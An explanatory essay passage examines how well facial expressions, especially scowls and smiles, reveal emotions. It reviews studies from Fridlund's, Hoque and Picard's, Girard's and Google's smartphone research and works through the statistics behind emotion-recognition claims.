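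Posed faces make the link between facial movements and emotion look stronger than it is. Barrett and colleagues compared the studies of posing with the 2017 meta-analysis and found that posed faces matched the predicted patterns more closely than spontaneous ones did, sometimes by a wide margin. *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* reports that observers also respond to the two differently. In its experiments, 2,408 people judged 1,244 moving expressions of eight emotions, with the same individuals supplying both the posed and the spontaneous ones. A system that does well on posed faces may therefore do worse on spontaneous ones, even if its task is only to match observers' judgments.

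### Actors' faces with and without the story

A one-line prompt such as "you have been insulted, and you are very angry" encourages actors to make a stereotyped face. For *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) instead used portraits from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. He had given professional actors detailed scenarios to portray, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. In Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, Barrett, one of the researchers, says the scenarios contained no emotion words.

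The team used 604 of the 731 photographs. It asked 839 people to rate the written scenarios for 13 emotions and assigned each scenario to the emotion with the highest typical rating. Three experts coded the faces by hand with FACS, because the team had found that automatic coding systematically got some action units wrong.

The researchers then scored how well each face matched the predicted pattern:

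match = 2 × (action units in both) / (action units in the face + action units in the pattern)

Suppose an actor playing the biker shows AUs 4, 7 and 25. The anger pattern consists of AUs 4, 5, 7 and 23, so the two sets share AUs 4 and 7. The match is twice the number of shared AUs divided by the combined size of the two sets, which is 4/7, or 0.57. The team treated 0.4 as a moderate match, so a face missing half the pattern could count as a scowl.

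Even so, most emotions had a median match below 0.4. Happiness reached 0.50, and fear and surprise 0.44. Awe scored 0.63, but only two scenarios involved it. The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and about half of all scowls occurred in scenarios with some other emotional meaning. Seeing a scowl was informative, since it raised the probability of anger from 21% (128 of the 604 scenarios) to about 50%, but an observer who inferred anger from a scowl would still have been wrong about half the time.

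The average match barely changed when the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 444 most intense scenarios (0.30, compared with 0.32 for all scenarios), although more intense scenarios might be expected to produce more typical faces. The average share of matching faces that belonged to a different emotion rose from 58% to 77%, possibly because intense scenarios tended to suggest several emotions at once. In one, a woman whose lover has rejected her confronts him as he leaves a restaurant with his wife.

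In the second part of the study, 842 people rated the faces alone and 845 rated each face together with its scenario. Ratings of the pairs had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scenarios alone and 0.66 with ratings of the faces alone. People relied on both the face and the scenario, but the scenario had the larger effect for every emotion except anger.

This is good evidence that skilled performers don't stick to the textbook faces, but weaker evidence about feelings, because nobody asked the actors what they felt. The "correct" emotion was the one readers inferred from a written scenario. The pictures were stills, and a photographer choosing portraits for a book may prefer striking faces to typical ones. A written scenario also gives a rater more information than a single photograph, so the comparison between them was uneven.

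### Would richer expressions do better?

Some researchers think that faces match emotions poorly because the six emotion categories are too broad. If "anger" covers irritation, outrage and contempt, no single facial expression will fit all of them well. Cowen argues in *Toward a high-dimensional taxonomy of emotional experience and expression* that people reliably distinguish dozens of varieties of emotion, and that different circumstances evoke them.

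In 2021, Alan Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to measure 16 kinds of facial expression in six million online videos from 144 countries, and other software to identify contexts such as weddings and sporting competitions. Each expression tended to appear in certain contexts, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. The study is strong evidence that people in different cultures don't move their faces arbitrarily, and it avoids the artificial prompts of laboratory research.

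The 70% describes how similar the regions were, not how often a face reveals an emotion. If an expression appeared in 30% of wedding videos and 10% of other videos in every region, the pattern would be perfectly preserved, yet most wedding videos would lack the expression. The context also doesn't establish what a person feels, since a wedding guest may be bored, jealous or moved to tears. The network had learned its categories from people's judgements of faces, so its measure of "anger" predicted whether observers would see anger. Without reports from the people in the videos, the study could not test whether the network was right about their feelings.

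Other researchers want to measure movement over time. *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori, 2023) describes an emotional display as a coordinated action of the face and body that unfolds in a particular context. A still photograph leaves most of this out.

In *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) propose that people continually appraise events, judging for example whether something is new or gets in their way. Each appraisal directly produces certain facial movements, which together form the expression. On this theory, observers infer the appraisals first, then use them to infer the emotion. This could explain why a driver in a traffic jam and a diner who has forgotten her reading glasses both lower their brows. Both have met an obstacle, though perhaps only the driver is angry.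 Software based on this theory might report "has met an obstacle", which is a more modest inference than "angry".

All these proposals could improve on matching a still face to one of six patterns. To show that they improve knowledge of what people feel, researchers would still need to compare their output with people's own reports. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) note in *The emotion–facial expression link* that several automatic tools were built on the assumption that facial expressions match feelings, while researchers were still debating this.

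### Faces as signals of intention

The psychologist Alan Fridlund's behavioural ecology view treats facial movements as signals that influence what other people do, not as displays of emotion. A scowl means something like "back off". An angry person may well send that message, but so may a calm parent warning a child, or a poker player who is bluffing. Emotion Researcher's *Debate* sets his position against those of Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend a revised basic-emotion view, and of James Russell.

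If Fridlund is right, expressions should depend on the audience and on what the person wants from it, and some evidence is consistent with this. Maori participants in New Zealand and Trobriand Islanders reliably read the wide-eyed, gasping face, which basic-emotion theorists assign to fear, as anger or a threat to do harm. Quickly raising the eyebrows can be a greeting, a thank-you, an invitation to flirt or a "yes" in parts of Polynesia, New Guinea and South America, while adults in Japan consider it an impolite greeting. Winning judo fighters' smiles depended more on whether they were interacting with an audience than on how happy they said they were.

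People also make faces when they are alone, which is a difficulty for Fridlund's theory. He answers that they may be addressing someone they imagine. This is plausible in many cases, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can seldom rule out an imagined audience. Feelings and intentions also overlap. Someone who wants another person to back off is often angry, so a scowl that signals the intention also carries some information about the emotion.

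An evolutionary account can accommodate both ideas. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that an emotion comes with an expression only if showing it to others tended to benefit our ancestors more than it harmed them. For example, a parent benefits from showing a child fear of a dangerous animal. The benefits of showing envy are less obvious, and envy, jealousy and regret appear to have no distinctive facial expression, which would leave an app no reliable way to detect them from faces.

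### Testing faces against feelings in daily life

Most studies in the 2017 meta-analysis took place in laboratories, whereas products are used in cars, shops and homes. In 2025, van Elburg and colleagues studied passengers on a simulated self-driving ride, which is a little closer to real use, but the simulator was still a laboratory setting and the passengers rated comfort rather than emotions.

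For a better test, researchers could use repeated phone surveys, as Meyers and colleagues did to study sadness. A camera would record the face just before each question. The researchers would count how often people scowled when they reported anger and when they didn't. Those two rates, together with how often people were angry, would give p(anger | scowl) for ordinary life.

Such a study would have its own problems. A phone's camera records its owner's face mainly while the owner is looking at the screen, which people seldom do during a quarrel. People who know they are being filmed may control their faces, and repeated questions may make them think about feelings they would otherwise have ignored. Strong anger is rare for most people, so the study would need many participants or many weeks to record enough of it.

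### What both sides accept

The two sides agree more than they appear to in their public arguments. Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl in anger more often than expected by chance, and say explicitly that facial movements are not meaningless. Keltner and Cordaro, on the other side, have written that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with an emotion. In the *Debate*, they add that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and call this an important departure from the strictest early versions of the theory.

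Basic-emotion theorists and Barrett's group still disagree about why expressions vary. The theorists think an emotion has a typical expression that other influences modify. Barrett's group thinks variation is normal, because people fit their movements to the situation. The difference matters a great deal for a theory of emotion but much less for reading faces with a camera above a till, because the faces vary whatever the cause.

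Both camps also want researchers to record more than the face. In an article published alongside the 2019 review, Cowen, Keltner, Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy proposed measuring the voice, head and body. Barrett's group wants researchers to record where people are, who they are with and what has just happened.

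## Does a smile mean that a person is happy?

Software is more likely to infer happiness correctly from a smile than anger from a scowl. Several laboratory studies have found a close link between smiling and amusement, and a weaker one between smiling and other pleasant feelings. But the probability that a smiling person is happy also depends on how often people smile when they aren't happy.

*Acted vs. natural frustration and delight* (Hoque and Picard, 2011) reported that about 90% of participants smiled while a web form was frustrating them. *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) described the experiments in full and tried to build software that could distinguish frustrated smiles from delighted ones. Picard had co-founded Affectiva, the company behind the AM-FED webcam videos, so this result did not come from an opponent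 of the technology.

### Acted frustration and real frustration

In the first experiment, a webcam recorded 15 employees of a large company while a computer program asked them to describe one of their most frustrating experiences, then one of their most delightful. The program encouraged them to show each feeling in their face and voice. Close to 90% did not smile while acting out frustration.

For the second experiment, the researchers told 27 graduate students that they would be testing the usability of a web form. It asked for ten biographical details and had a large timer in the middle of the screen. A message stated that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes, a figure the researchers had made up. The form then went wrong in a fixed order:

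1. It rejected the first attempt because of the format of the date and time, which the instructions had not specified.
2. It rejected the second because the "About Me" answer was shorter than 500 characters. The students had to fill in everything again, and the researchers had disabled the usual ways of copying text.
3. It accepted the third but then showed a series of almost unreadable CAPTCHAs and rejected every answer.
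4. It asked the students to look at the camera and explain why they, unlike most people, had not finished in time.

Afterwards the students watched a video of a baby laughing uncontrollably and told a funny story. They rated how frustrated and how delighted they had been. Close to 90% had smiled during the frustrating part, despite reporting significant frustration. Two were so annoyed that they didn't want to tell a funny story.

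The team then trained five standard classifiers to sort clips of people talking to the camera into frustration, delight and neutral, using measurements of the face and voice averaged over each clip. The best classifier was right on 88% of the acted clips and 48% of the elicited ones. Always choosing "neutral" would have been right on 38% of the elicited clips.

The experiments differed in more than acting. They involved different people, and describing an old grievance is a different task from explaining a failure that has just happened. The samples were also small, with 45 acted clips and 72 elicited ones. Still, a fall of 40 points is large, and it fits the other evidence that posed faces are closer to the textbook patterns.

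The 90% figure may not apply to other frustrated people. The students were talking to a camera at their own university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and may have smiled out of politeness. Hoque and colleagues also suggest that successful students may use smiling to cope with setbacks. The figure is also the share of students who smiled at some point during a clip of about half a minute. Some began with a big smile and then hardly smiled again, so a single photograph of each student would probably have shown fewer smiles.

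### How much does a smile tell an observer?

Suppose a person at a computer is equally likely to be delighted or frustrated. Everyone smiles in delight, and 90% smile in frustration. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a smiling person is delighted:

p(delight | smile) = p(smile | delight) × p(delight) / p(smile)

= (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 53%

Before seeing the smile, an observer would have estimated the probability at 50%, so the smile adds almost no information. In the acted clips, only about 10% smiled in frustration, so the same calculation gives 0.5/0.55, or 91%. A developer who tested a product only on actors could therefore rely heavily on smiles, even though they are nearly useless as a sign when people are really frustrated.

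As with scowls and anger, the answer also depends on how common the emotion is. The last two rows of this table use invented numbers.

| Situation | Delighted beforehand | Smile if delighted | Smile if not | Delighted, given a smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frustration or delight | 50% | 100% | 90% | 53% |
| Acted frustration or delight | 50% | 100% | 10% | 91% |
| Faulty web form that pleases few users | 10% | 100% | 90% | 11% |
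| Popular comedy film | 70% | 80% | 20% | 90% |

A smile detector could give the same output for someone filling in the web form, who is probably frustrated, as for someone watching the comedy, who is probably delighted.

A straight face can be more informative than a smile. In the first row, it rules out delight because every delighted person in the example smiles. If only 95% did, a straight face would lower the probability of delight from 50% to 33%. But few people in the example keep a straight face, so the software would rarely have that evidence.

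### How the two kinds of smile rise and fall

Still photographs were little help in telling delighted smiles from frustrated ones. When the researchers showed 12 people eight pictures of smiling participants, nobody got more than four right. Video was more promising because delighted smiles often built up gradually, while frustrated smiles appeared quickly and soon faded, according to MIT News' *Is that smile real or fake?* (2012).

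To use this difference, Hoque and colleagues took 34 smiles, 20 frustrated and 14 delighted, from footage of students filling in the form or watching the baby. Software gave every frame a smile score from 0 to 100, producing a curve for each smile. The researchers cut each curve into one-second pieces and described each piece by its average score, its peak relative to the clip's highest peak, its slope, and the share of its frames above the clip's average. They joined these numbers in order, padded them with zeros to equal length, compressed the result and gave it to a support vector machine.

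This classifier was 92% accurate and identified every frustrated smile, but timing may explain only part of its success. A simpler version that averaged the pieces, losing their order, still classified 29 of the 34 clips correctly (85%). Delighted smiles were also stronger than frustrated ones, with an average score of 76 compared with 47, and lasted about 14 seconds compared with 7. The researchers had filled the shorter clips with zeros, so the classifier could have used the length of a smile to tell them apart. That length may partly reflect the activity, since a funny video, unlike a form, keeps giving people reasons to smile.

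With so few clips, the accuracy is also uncertain. If the classifier got 31 of 34 right, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 97%. The researchers tested the classifier on one clip at a time after training it on all the others, which could include another smile from the same student. They acknowledge that this method can overestimate accuracy.

Ten people who had not seen any labelled examples judged the same clips without sound. They recognised 84% of the delighted smiles and 54% of the frustrated ones. The researchers report an overall accuracy of 69%, the average of those two rates, but the judges were right on about 66% of all clips because there were more frustrated smiles than delighted ones.

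The judges could tell the smiles apart to some extent, so it is too harsh to call the 54% "below chance", as Hoque and colleagues do because 59% of the clips were frustrated. Someone who answered "frustrated" at random 59% of the time would also give that answer for 59% of the delighted smiles, whereas the judges did so for only 16%. They did lean towards "delighted", which they chose for about 62% of the clips.

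### Do smiling eyes show real enjoyment?

Another way to identify happy smiles is to look at the eyes. In 1862 the French anatomist Guillaume Duchenne noted that the muscle around the eye contracts in smiles of spontaneous enjoyment but not in posed ones. In *The Duchenne smile* (1990), Paul Ekman and two colleagues compared smiles with and without this contraction in people who watched pleasant and unpleasant films alone. Unlike other smiles, Duchenne smiles, which combine AU12 with AU6, were more common during the pleasant films and were related to viewers' reports of positive emotion.

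If this rule were dependable, a detector could discard polite smiles by checking for AU6. The rule rests on the traditional belief that people can't contract the eye muscle at will, but The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a 2009 experiment in which participants produced Duchenne smiles as often when pretending to be amused as when they really were. The Duchenne smiles also had a stronger AU12, whether the amusement was real or feigned, which suggested that AU6 may simply accompany any broad smile.

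*Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile* (Girard, Shandar and colleagues, 2019) tested that explanation on 751 smiles from 136 young adults. Participants heard a joke, improvised a silly song, had darts thrown at a board near their head, and kept a hand in ice water. After each task they rated how happy, joyful or amused they had felt. Expert coders graded AU6 and AU12 in every frame of the most intense part of each task, which was about 15 seconds long.

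The strengths of AU6 and AU12 had a correlation of 0.64 with each other. Their correlations with amusement were much lower, at 0.21 for AU6 and 0.28 for AU12. If amusement depends on both movements in a straight-line way, these three numbers give a rough estimate of what AU6 adds once the strength of AU12 is known:

(0.21 − 0.28 × 0.64) / (1 − 0.64²) ≈ 0.05

Among smiles with equally strong AU12, a one-standard-deviation increase in AU6 goes with only 0.05 standard deviations more amusement. The researchers' fuller model, which also allowed for differences between participants, gave 0.08. Without AU12 in the model, the effect of AU6 was 0.22, so allowing for the strength of the smile reduced it by 64%. When they reversed the model to predict AU6 from amusement, allowing for AU12 reduced the effect by 79%.

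Cheek raising (AU6) may still carry a little extra information. The plausible range for its effect ran from −0.02 to 0.17, and in strong smiles, more AU6 went with more amusement. Two features of the data could also have made AU6 look less useful than it is. The coders agreed less well on AU6 (0.70) than on AU12 (0.84), and a model that includes two related measures tends to underestimate the effect of the noisier one. Participants also gave only one rating per task, even if they had smiled several times during it.

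In an expanded version of the study, Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2021) asked other people to rate videos of the same smiles. AU6 gave more information about how positive a smile looked to observers than about how positive the smiling person had felt. An algorithm trained on observers' labels may therefore learn to rely too much on AU6 as a sign of what people on camera feel.

Some researchers still defend the Duchenne smile as a sign of happiness. Sheldon and colleagues (2021), in *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood*, argue that it evolved to signal habitual happiness. They consider the signal honest because unhappy people find it difficult to produce. A published reply, *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, re-examined the studies they cited and judged most of them inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete or misread. It adds that no single experiment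 shows that Duchenne smiles indicate only felt pleasure. That standard is demanding, since a smile can be useful evidence of pleasure even if it also occurs for other reasons. But the claim that unhappy people struggle to produce these smiles is hard to reconcile with the 2009 experiment.

### Smiling for company

*Social and emotional messages of smiling* (Kraut and Johnston, 1979) used observations of bowlers to examine whether people smile because they are happy or because they are with others. Bowlers see the result of a roll while facing the pins and turn to their friends only afterwards, so the two explanations can be tested separately. The paper reported that bowlers often smiled while looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a spare or a strike. In a second set of observations, covering 166 balls, they rarely smiled while facing the pins and often smiled at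 their friends.

The pattern was similar among 663 pedestrians, who smiled much more when talking but only slightly more in pleasant weather. Ice hockey fans, however, smiled both when they were socially involved and when something good happened to their team. Kraut and Johnston concluded that smiling has a strong link to social motives but an "erratic" one to emotional experience. In *Why Bowlers Smile*, Kraut says other researchers have replicated the work several times.

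Kraut and Johnston inferred happiness from events such as strikes, so they couldn't be sure how the bowlers felt. *Are smiles a sign of happiness?*, a later study of Olympic gold medallists, has more direct evidence because some of the winners reported how they had felt. They described similar happiness throughout the medal ceremony but smiled mainly while interacting with other people, and much less while waiting behind the podium or listening to the anthem. They gave these reports afterwards, though, and may have remembered the whole ceremony as one happy event.

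Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, brought the question into the laboratory. He showed 64 students a 13-minute video of babies, a playful dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch, while electrodes on their cheeks measured the muscle that produces AU12. To hide the purpose, he told them that the electrodes on the face and head detected brain waves. There were 16 students in each of four situations:

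| Situation | Left-cheek activity (log scale) | Right-cheek activity (log scale) | Reported happiness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came alone and watched alone | 1.20 | 1.33 | 58 |
| Watched alone, believed a friend was taking tests nearby | 1.28 | 1.32 | 61 |
| Watched alone, believed a friend was watching the same video elsewhere | 1.44 | 1.43 | 54 |
| Watched beside a friend | 1.45 | 1.44 | 65 |

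Students who only imagined a friend watching smiled about as much as those sitting next to one, even though they reported the lowest average happiness. The differences in happiness between groups were small enough to be due to chance, and happier students within each group did not reliably smile more. After conversion from the log scale, students sitting next to a friend showed about 85% more left-cheek activity and about a third more right-cheek activity than students who came alone.

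Fridlund described the experiment to 24 other undergraduates and five advanced students of the face and emotion. Both groups wrongly predicted that smiling and happiness would rise together across the four situations.

Fridlund's groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest link with happiness. A single rating for a 13-minute video is also a poor measure of how someone felt during a particular joke. But Fridlund cites an earlier experiment with a similar result. People watching alone reported equal happiness during films of a monkey, a dog and the ocean, although they smiled a lot at the animals and hardly at all at the ocean. People can evidently be happy while showing a face that a detector would score as neutral.

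### Smiles in Holocaust survivors' testimonies

Most of these studies involved mild feelings. In *Smiling Regulates Emotion During Traumatic Recollection*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 1,965 hours of video in which 978 Holocaust survivors described their lives before, during and after the war. Their software first searched for raised lip corners and found 287,991 possible smiles. A classifier then reduced these to 126,812 by also using other facial movements and the emotional tone of the voice.

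The researchers then estimated whether each smile came at a positive, neutral or negative moment. They used a language model to infer from the transcript how the survivor had probably felt during the events described, and other software to infer from the voice how the survivor felt while speaking. By these two measures, 18% and 19% of the smiles came at negative moments.

Both steps introduce errors. In the clips that people checked, 81% of the smiles the detector found were real. If that holds for the whole archive, about 24,000 of the detections were false alarms, roughly as many as the 23,624 smiles detected at moments the language model judged negative. Grief can also stretch the lips, so false alarms may cluster at painful moments. If they do, the true share of smiles that occurred at negative moments is lower. The language model matched the majority judgment of human annotators only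 53% of the time on feelings during the events, and the voice software matched it 72% of the time on feelings during the interview.

People found the smiles hard to interpret too. Six annotators, four of them trained Holocaust historians, labeled each smile as genuine, polite, masking or not a smile. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One former doctor smiled as he recalled digging up corpses to study anatomy because the hospital had run out of bodies. Even after discussion, two annotators could not agree whether his smile was genuine or masked something else. An annotator said another survivor's smile shielded both her and the interviewer from the horror she was describing.

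Ma and colleagues argue that such smiles help survivors manage their emotions. When survivors smiled at a negative moment, their next sentence tended to be more positive than after a negative moment without a smile. This was true of about three quarters of the survivors by the transcript measure. But the smile may not have caused the change, because people may smile when they are about to turn to an easier memory.

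In *New psychology research uncovers an unexpected benefit of smiling*, Dolan (2025) reports an experiment in which people who smiled spontaneously during a painful task had lower heart rates and felt better afterwards. Smiling may have helped them, or people who cope well with pain may be more likely to smile.

### When smiling and pleasure go together

The testimonies also contain evidence for the ordinary view that smiles show happiness. Survivors smiled more when discussing childhood or liberation and less when discussing captivity or forced labour. They smiled least in the middle of the interviews, when they talked most about the war. A study described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology compared ratings of 162 photographed faces with the moods the people reported. People who reported better moods had smiles that looked stronger and more genuine.

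Fridlund's results may differ from these findings, and from the close link between smiling and amusement in laboratory studies, partly because he compared different people, who vary in how readily they smile. Suppose Ana's smile score rises from 10 when she is bored to 30 when she is delighted, while Ben's rises from 60 to 80. Both smile more when delighted, but Ben scores higher when bored than Ana does when delighted. A system that compared each person with their own usual level would avoid judging a bored Ben happier than a delighted Ana, but it would need earlier recordings of each person and would still misread Ben when he smiled out of politeness.

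Girard, whose work cast doubt on the Duchenne smile, said it might be possible to detect from a smile how strongly someone feels positive emotion (Spice, in *Carnegie Mellon study questions influential Duchenne smile hypothesis*). In his data, the strengths of AU6 and AU12, together with the participant's sex and individual differences, explained about 30% of the variation in reported amusement. Adding the timing of the smile and what was happening when it appeared might explain more.

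## Can smiles counted over days or across crowds measure mood?

A single smile is weak evidence of how someone feels, because people also smile out of politeness, embarrassment or frustration. Some researchers try to solve this by averaging many smiles, from one person over several days or from a crowd. They hope that polite and frustrated smiles are about as common on good days as on bad ones, so that a rise in the average reflects a rise in happiness.

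The argument treats each smile score as a sum:

smile score = usual level + effect of mood + effect of the situation + random error

Averaging many clips can reveal an effect of mood that is too small to detect in one. Suppose the random error in a clip's score has a standard deviation of 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a good mood raises a person's scores by 2 points. If the error is averaged over n independent clips, its standard deviation falls to 20/√n, which is 1 point for 400 clips and 0.2 points for 10,000.

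### What averaging can't remove

Clips from the same day are not independent, because one long meeting or one funny conversation affects many of them. If any two clips from a day have a correlation of r, the error in the day's average is

20 × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

The error would be 1.3 points if the 230 clips were independent. If clips from the same day have a correlation of only 0.05, it rises to 4.7 points and stays above 4.4 however many clips the camera records that day. Recording more days reduces the error much more than recording more clips per day.

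A bigger problem arises when the situation differs systematically between the days being compared. Company is the obvious example, since people smile much more when talking to someone, as Kraut and Johnston found among pedestrians. Helliwell and Wang (2011), in *Weekends and Subjective Well-Being*, analysed 527,281 telephone interviews from a daily US poll run by Gallup and Healthways. Respondents spent an average of 7.1 hours with friends or family on weekend days and 5.4 hours on weekdays, counting calls and online messages.

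Suppose people smile 30% of the time in company and 5% of the time alone, whatever their mood. If they are awake for 16 hours a day and spend about 7.1 of those hours in company at weekends and 5.4 on weekdays, they would smile 16.1% of the time at weekends and 13.4% on weekdays. Smiling would be a fifth more frequent at weekends with no change in mood. More cameras would measure this difference more precisely but not remove it.

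A constant bias doesn't affect comparisons. If a camera adds 10 points to everyone's score every day, the difference between Saturday's and Tuesday's scores is still correct. A bias can be mistaken for a change in mood only if it varies with the days, places or people being compared.

Comparisons between countries are especially vulnerable to bias. In *Collective smile*, Abdullah, Murnane and colleagues (2015) proposed a "Smile Index" of societal happiness and detected smiles in 9 million geolocated images. If half the images showed a smile and all were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.03 percentage points. That margin doesn't account for differences in who posts photographs, which ones they choose, and whether they usually smile for a camera.

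The company Jetpac ranked countries by the smiles in their Instagram photographs, and the UK came 62nd, according to HuffPost UK. Jetpac's chief executive called all previous methods, such as surveys, "indirect". But people answering a survey at least report how they feel, whereas Jetpac's ranking may partly reflect how people habitually pose for photographs.

### MIT's Mood Meter

In spring 2011, MIT celebrated its 150th anniversary with a festival of art and science. For ten weeks, cameras counted smiles at four busy places on campus: the entrance to the student centre, two main corridors and an open area between research groups. Hernandez, Hoque and colleagues describe the project in *Mood Meter*. Two of its makers, Hoque and Picard, had also studied frustrated smiles.

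Each installation worked as follows:

1. Software found every face in the camera's view and gave it a smile score from 0 to 100, based on the geometry of the face.
2. A large screen showed the live video, with a green smiley over each smiling face and a yellow neutral one over the others. The threshold was 50.
3. A "barometer" on the screen showed the average score. Two people with scores of 70 and 80 produced a reading of 75.
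4. When the average passed 50, the software drew a bow tie on everyone.
5. Every two seconds, a laptop sent the number of faces and their average score to a server, which updated a public website.

In a test on 178 photographs of posed expressions, the software recognised all 29 happy faces. Its precision was 0.69, so it must also have labelled about 13 faces showing other emotions as happy.

The researchers calculated a figure for each day by averaging all the barometer readings taken while a face was in view, first at each site and then across sites. This gives more weight to people who linger. Suppose one student grins at the screen for a minute, producing 30 readings of 90, while 20 others walk past one at a time, each producing a single reading of 10. The average reading is 58, but the average person's score is about 14. The researchers couldn't correct for this because the software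 didn't follow individuals over time.

The results matched what most people would expect of a campus. Smile scores were higher at weekends than on weekdays, although fewer people passed the cameras. A two-day public holiday showed the same pattern. The lowest scores came on the working days before the deadline for doctoral theses and before the last day of classes. The highest came on the day after graduation, a Saturday.

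Changes in mood could explain all of this, but so could changes in who stopped to use the screen. The researchers sent a survey to university mailing lists afterwards and received 300 responses, though not everyone answered every question. About 72% said they were more inclined to interact when in a good mood, and 80% said they were more likely to when they had free time. A student rushing to finish a thesis might walk past a display she would have grinned at a week earlier, and her score would fall even if she felt much the same.

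The display also caused many of the smiles it counted. Nearly 97% of respondents said it had made them smile, and 76% of those who rated its effect on their mood said they felt at least slightly better for a moment. People in groups often urged each other to smile so that the bow ties would appear. According to *Smile, MIT! You're on the Mood Meter*, a report in the campus newspaper The Tech, the software registered any expression other than a smile as neutral. One of the makers said they wanted to "cheer up the whole mood of MIT".

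A few people reacted differently. One respondent felt pressure to act happy for the camera, and said it "pushed me toward being less happy". Students from rival laboratories printed pictures of smiling faces and hung them in front of a camera to raise their building's reading. The researchers left the periods when the pictures were up out of their analysis.

Hernandez and colleagues knew that the name "mood meter" overstated what the project measured, and wrote that mood is technically a long-term state and not "a snapshot of smiles". At one point they decided to call the project "smile meter", but the festival's arts committee strongly preferred "mood meter". The researchers also suggested repeating the study with the projectors off to measure how much smiling the display caused.

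### Google's week of phone videos

In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, reported in December 2025, Google researchers analysed 405,448 video clips of 233 US adults, recorded over a week by the front cameras of their own phones. The study used no screen that rewarded smiling. After the owner unlocked the phone, an app recorded eight-second clips for up to ten minutes, as long as a face was visible. Participants uploaded about 230 clips a day on average.

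A neural network estimated the probability of a smile in each usable frame. The researchers took the logarithm of this probability, called it "smile intensity", and averaged it over each clip. They then subtracted each person's average, so that someone who always smiles a lot would not distort the comparison between days.

Smile intensity was lowest on Monday and highest on Sunday. Across the seven days, its correlation with happiness in the Gallup poll was 0.92. On weekdays, smile intensity dipped at about 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. and rose in the evening. The daily rhythm had a correlation of 0.80 with the results of an earlier survey. People's scores were also slightly higher on days when they walked more or were exposed to more light, both of which earlier research has linked to well-being.

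The researchers make a reasonable case for the method. Questionnaires interrupt people, rely on memory and may encourage socially acceptable answers, and few people will fill them in for months. A phone can record behaviour many times a day with no effort from its owner, and people have less reason to smile politely at a phone than at a customer or an interviewer. The researchers also accept that a smile is an imperfect proxy for happiness, and that they did not know what was on the screen when somebody smiled.

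They did not report asking the participants how they felt. Both correlations compare the participants' smiles with the feelings of other people.

### How strong is a correlation of 0.92?

The figure of 0.92 comes from seven pairs of numbers, one for each day of the week, however many clips went into each average. A standard method gives an approximate 95% confidence interval by transforming the correlation, adding a margin and transforming it back:

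arctanh(0.92) ± 1.96/√(7 − 3) = 1.59 ± 0.98

The resulting interval is 0.54 to 0.99. Even this assumes that the seven days are independent observations, which is doubtful because Saturday and Sunday share a cause of extra happiness.

Google compared its results with Helliwell and Wang's analysis of the Gallup poll. Their 2011 working paper gives these averages for each day:

| Day | Felt happy for much of the day | Smiled or laughed a lot | Rating of life as a whole (0–10) |
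|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 86.8% | 80.4% | 6.59 |
| Tuesday | 86.9% | 80.8% | 6.59 |
| Wednesday | 86.9% | 80.7% | 6.58 |
| Thursday | 86.6% | 80.9% | 6.58 |
| Friday | 88.1% | 82.3% | 6.56 |
| Saturday | 89.8% | 84.1% | 6.60 |
| Sunday | 90.1% | 84.2% | 6.56 |

Happiness hardly changes from Monday to Thursday, then rises, so almost anything else that rises at weekends will correlate strongly with it. A variable that is 1 on Saturday and Sunday and 0 on every other day has a correlation of 0.94 with the poll's happiness column, which is about as high as the correlation for the data from Google's 233 phones.

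The poll also asked people whether they had smiled or laughed a lot the day before. Google's smile intensity had a correlation of 0.93 with those answers, almost the same as with happiness. Reported happiness and reported smiling had a correlation of 0.99, so we can't tell from the weekly pattern which of the two the phones were tracking, though the simplest reading is that they tracked smiling.

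People's ratings of their lives as a whole had no weekly pattern. A smile score that rises every weekend therefore can't be measuring life satisfaction, which is usually considered part of well-being.

Time with other people could explain much of the weekend rise in both smiling and happiness. In the 2011 paper, Helliwell and Wang attribute about half of the rise in happiness to extra time with friends and family. In *How Was the Weekend?* (2015), they found that among full-time workers who described their workplace as trusting, the share who had smiled or laughed a lot was 2.6 percentage points higher at weekends than on weekdays. After they allowed for social time, the share was 0.4 points lower at weekends, and the weekend rise in happiness also disappeared.

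If being with others makes people both smile more and feel happier, smiling and happiness will rise together every weekend, even if happiness itself has no effect on smiling.

Google's researchers argue that private phone use reduces social smiling, and participants were told to delete any clip with someone else in it. But people use phones to talk to friends. In Fridlund's experiment, imagining a friend watching increased smiling, and someone reading a friend's message on a Saturday night may well smile for a similar reason.

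### Averages and individuals

A strong correlation between averages can hide an almost complete lack of correlation between individuals. Suppose weekends raise both smiling and happiness by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is about the size of the rise in happiness in the Gallup data, and nothing else links them. In a large enough sample, the seven daily averages would be almost perfectly correlated. Across individual people and days, the correlation would be

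0.1 × 0.1 × (2/7) × (5/7) ≈ 0.002

An employer or doctor who used the smile score to judge whether one person was happy on a given day might learn almost nothing. Google's results don't show that the score is this uninformative, but they don't rule it out.

In Google's model, the weekend effect was small compared with differences between people. Smile intensity was 0.07 units higher at weekends, while people's usual levels had a standard deviation of about 0.87 units, some 12 times as large.

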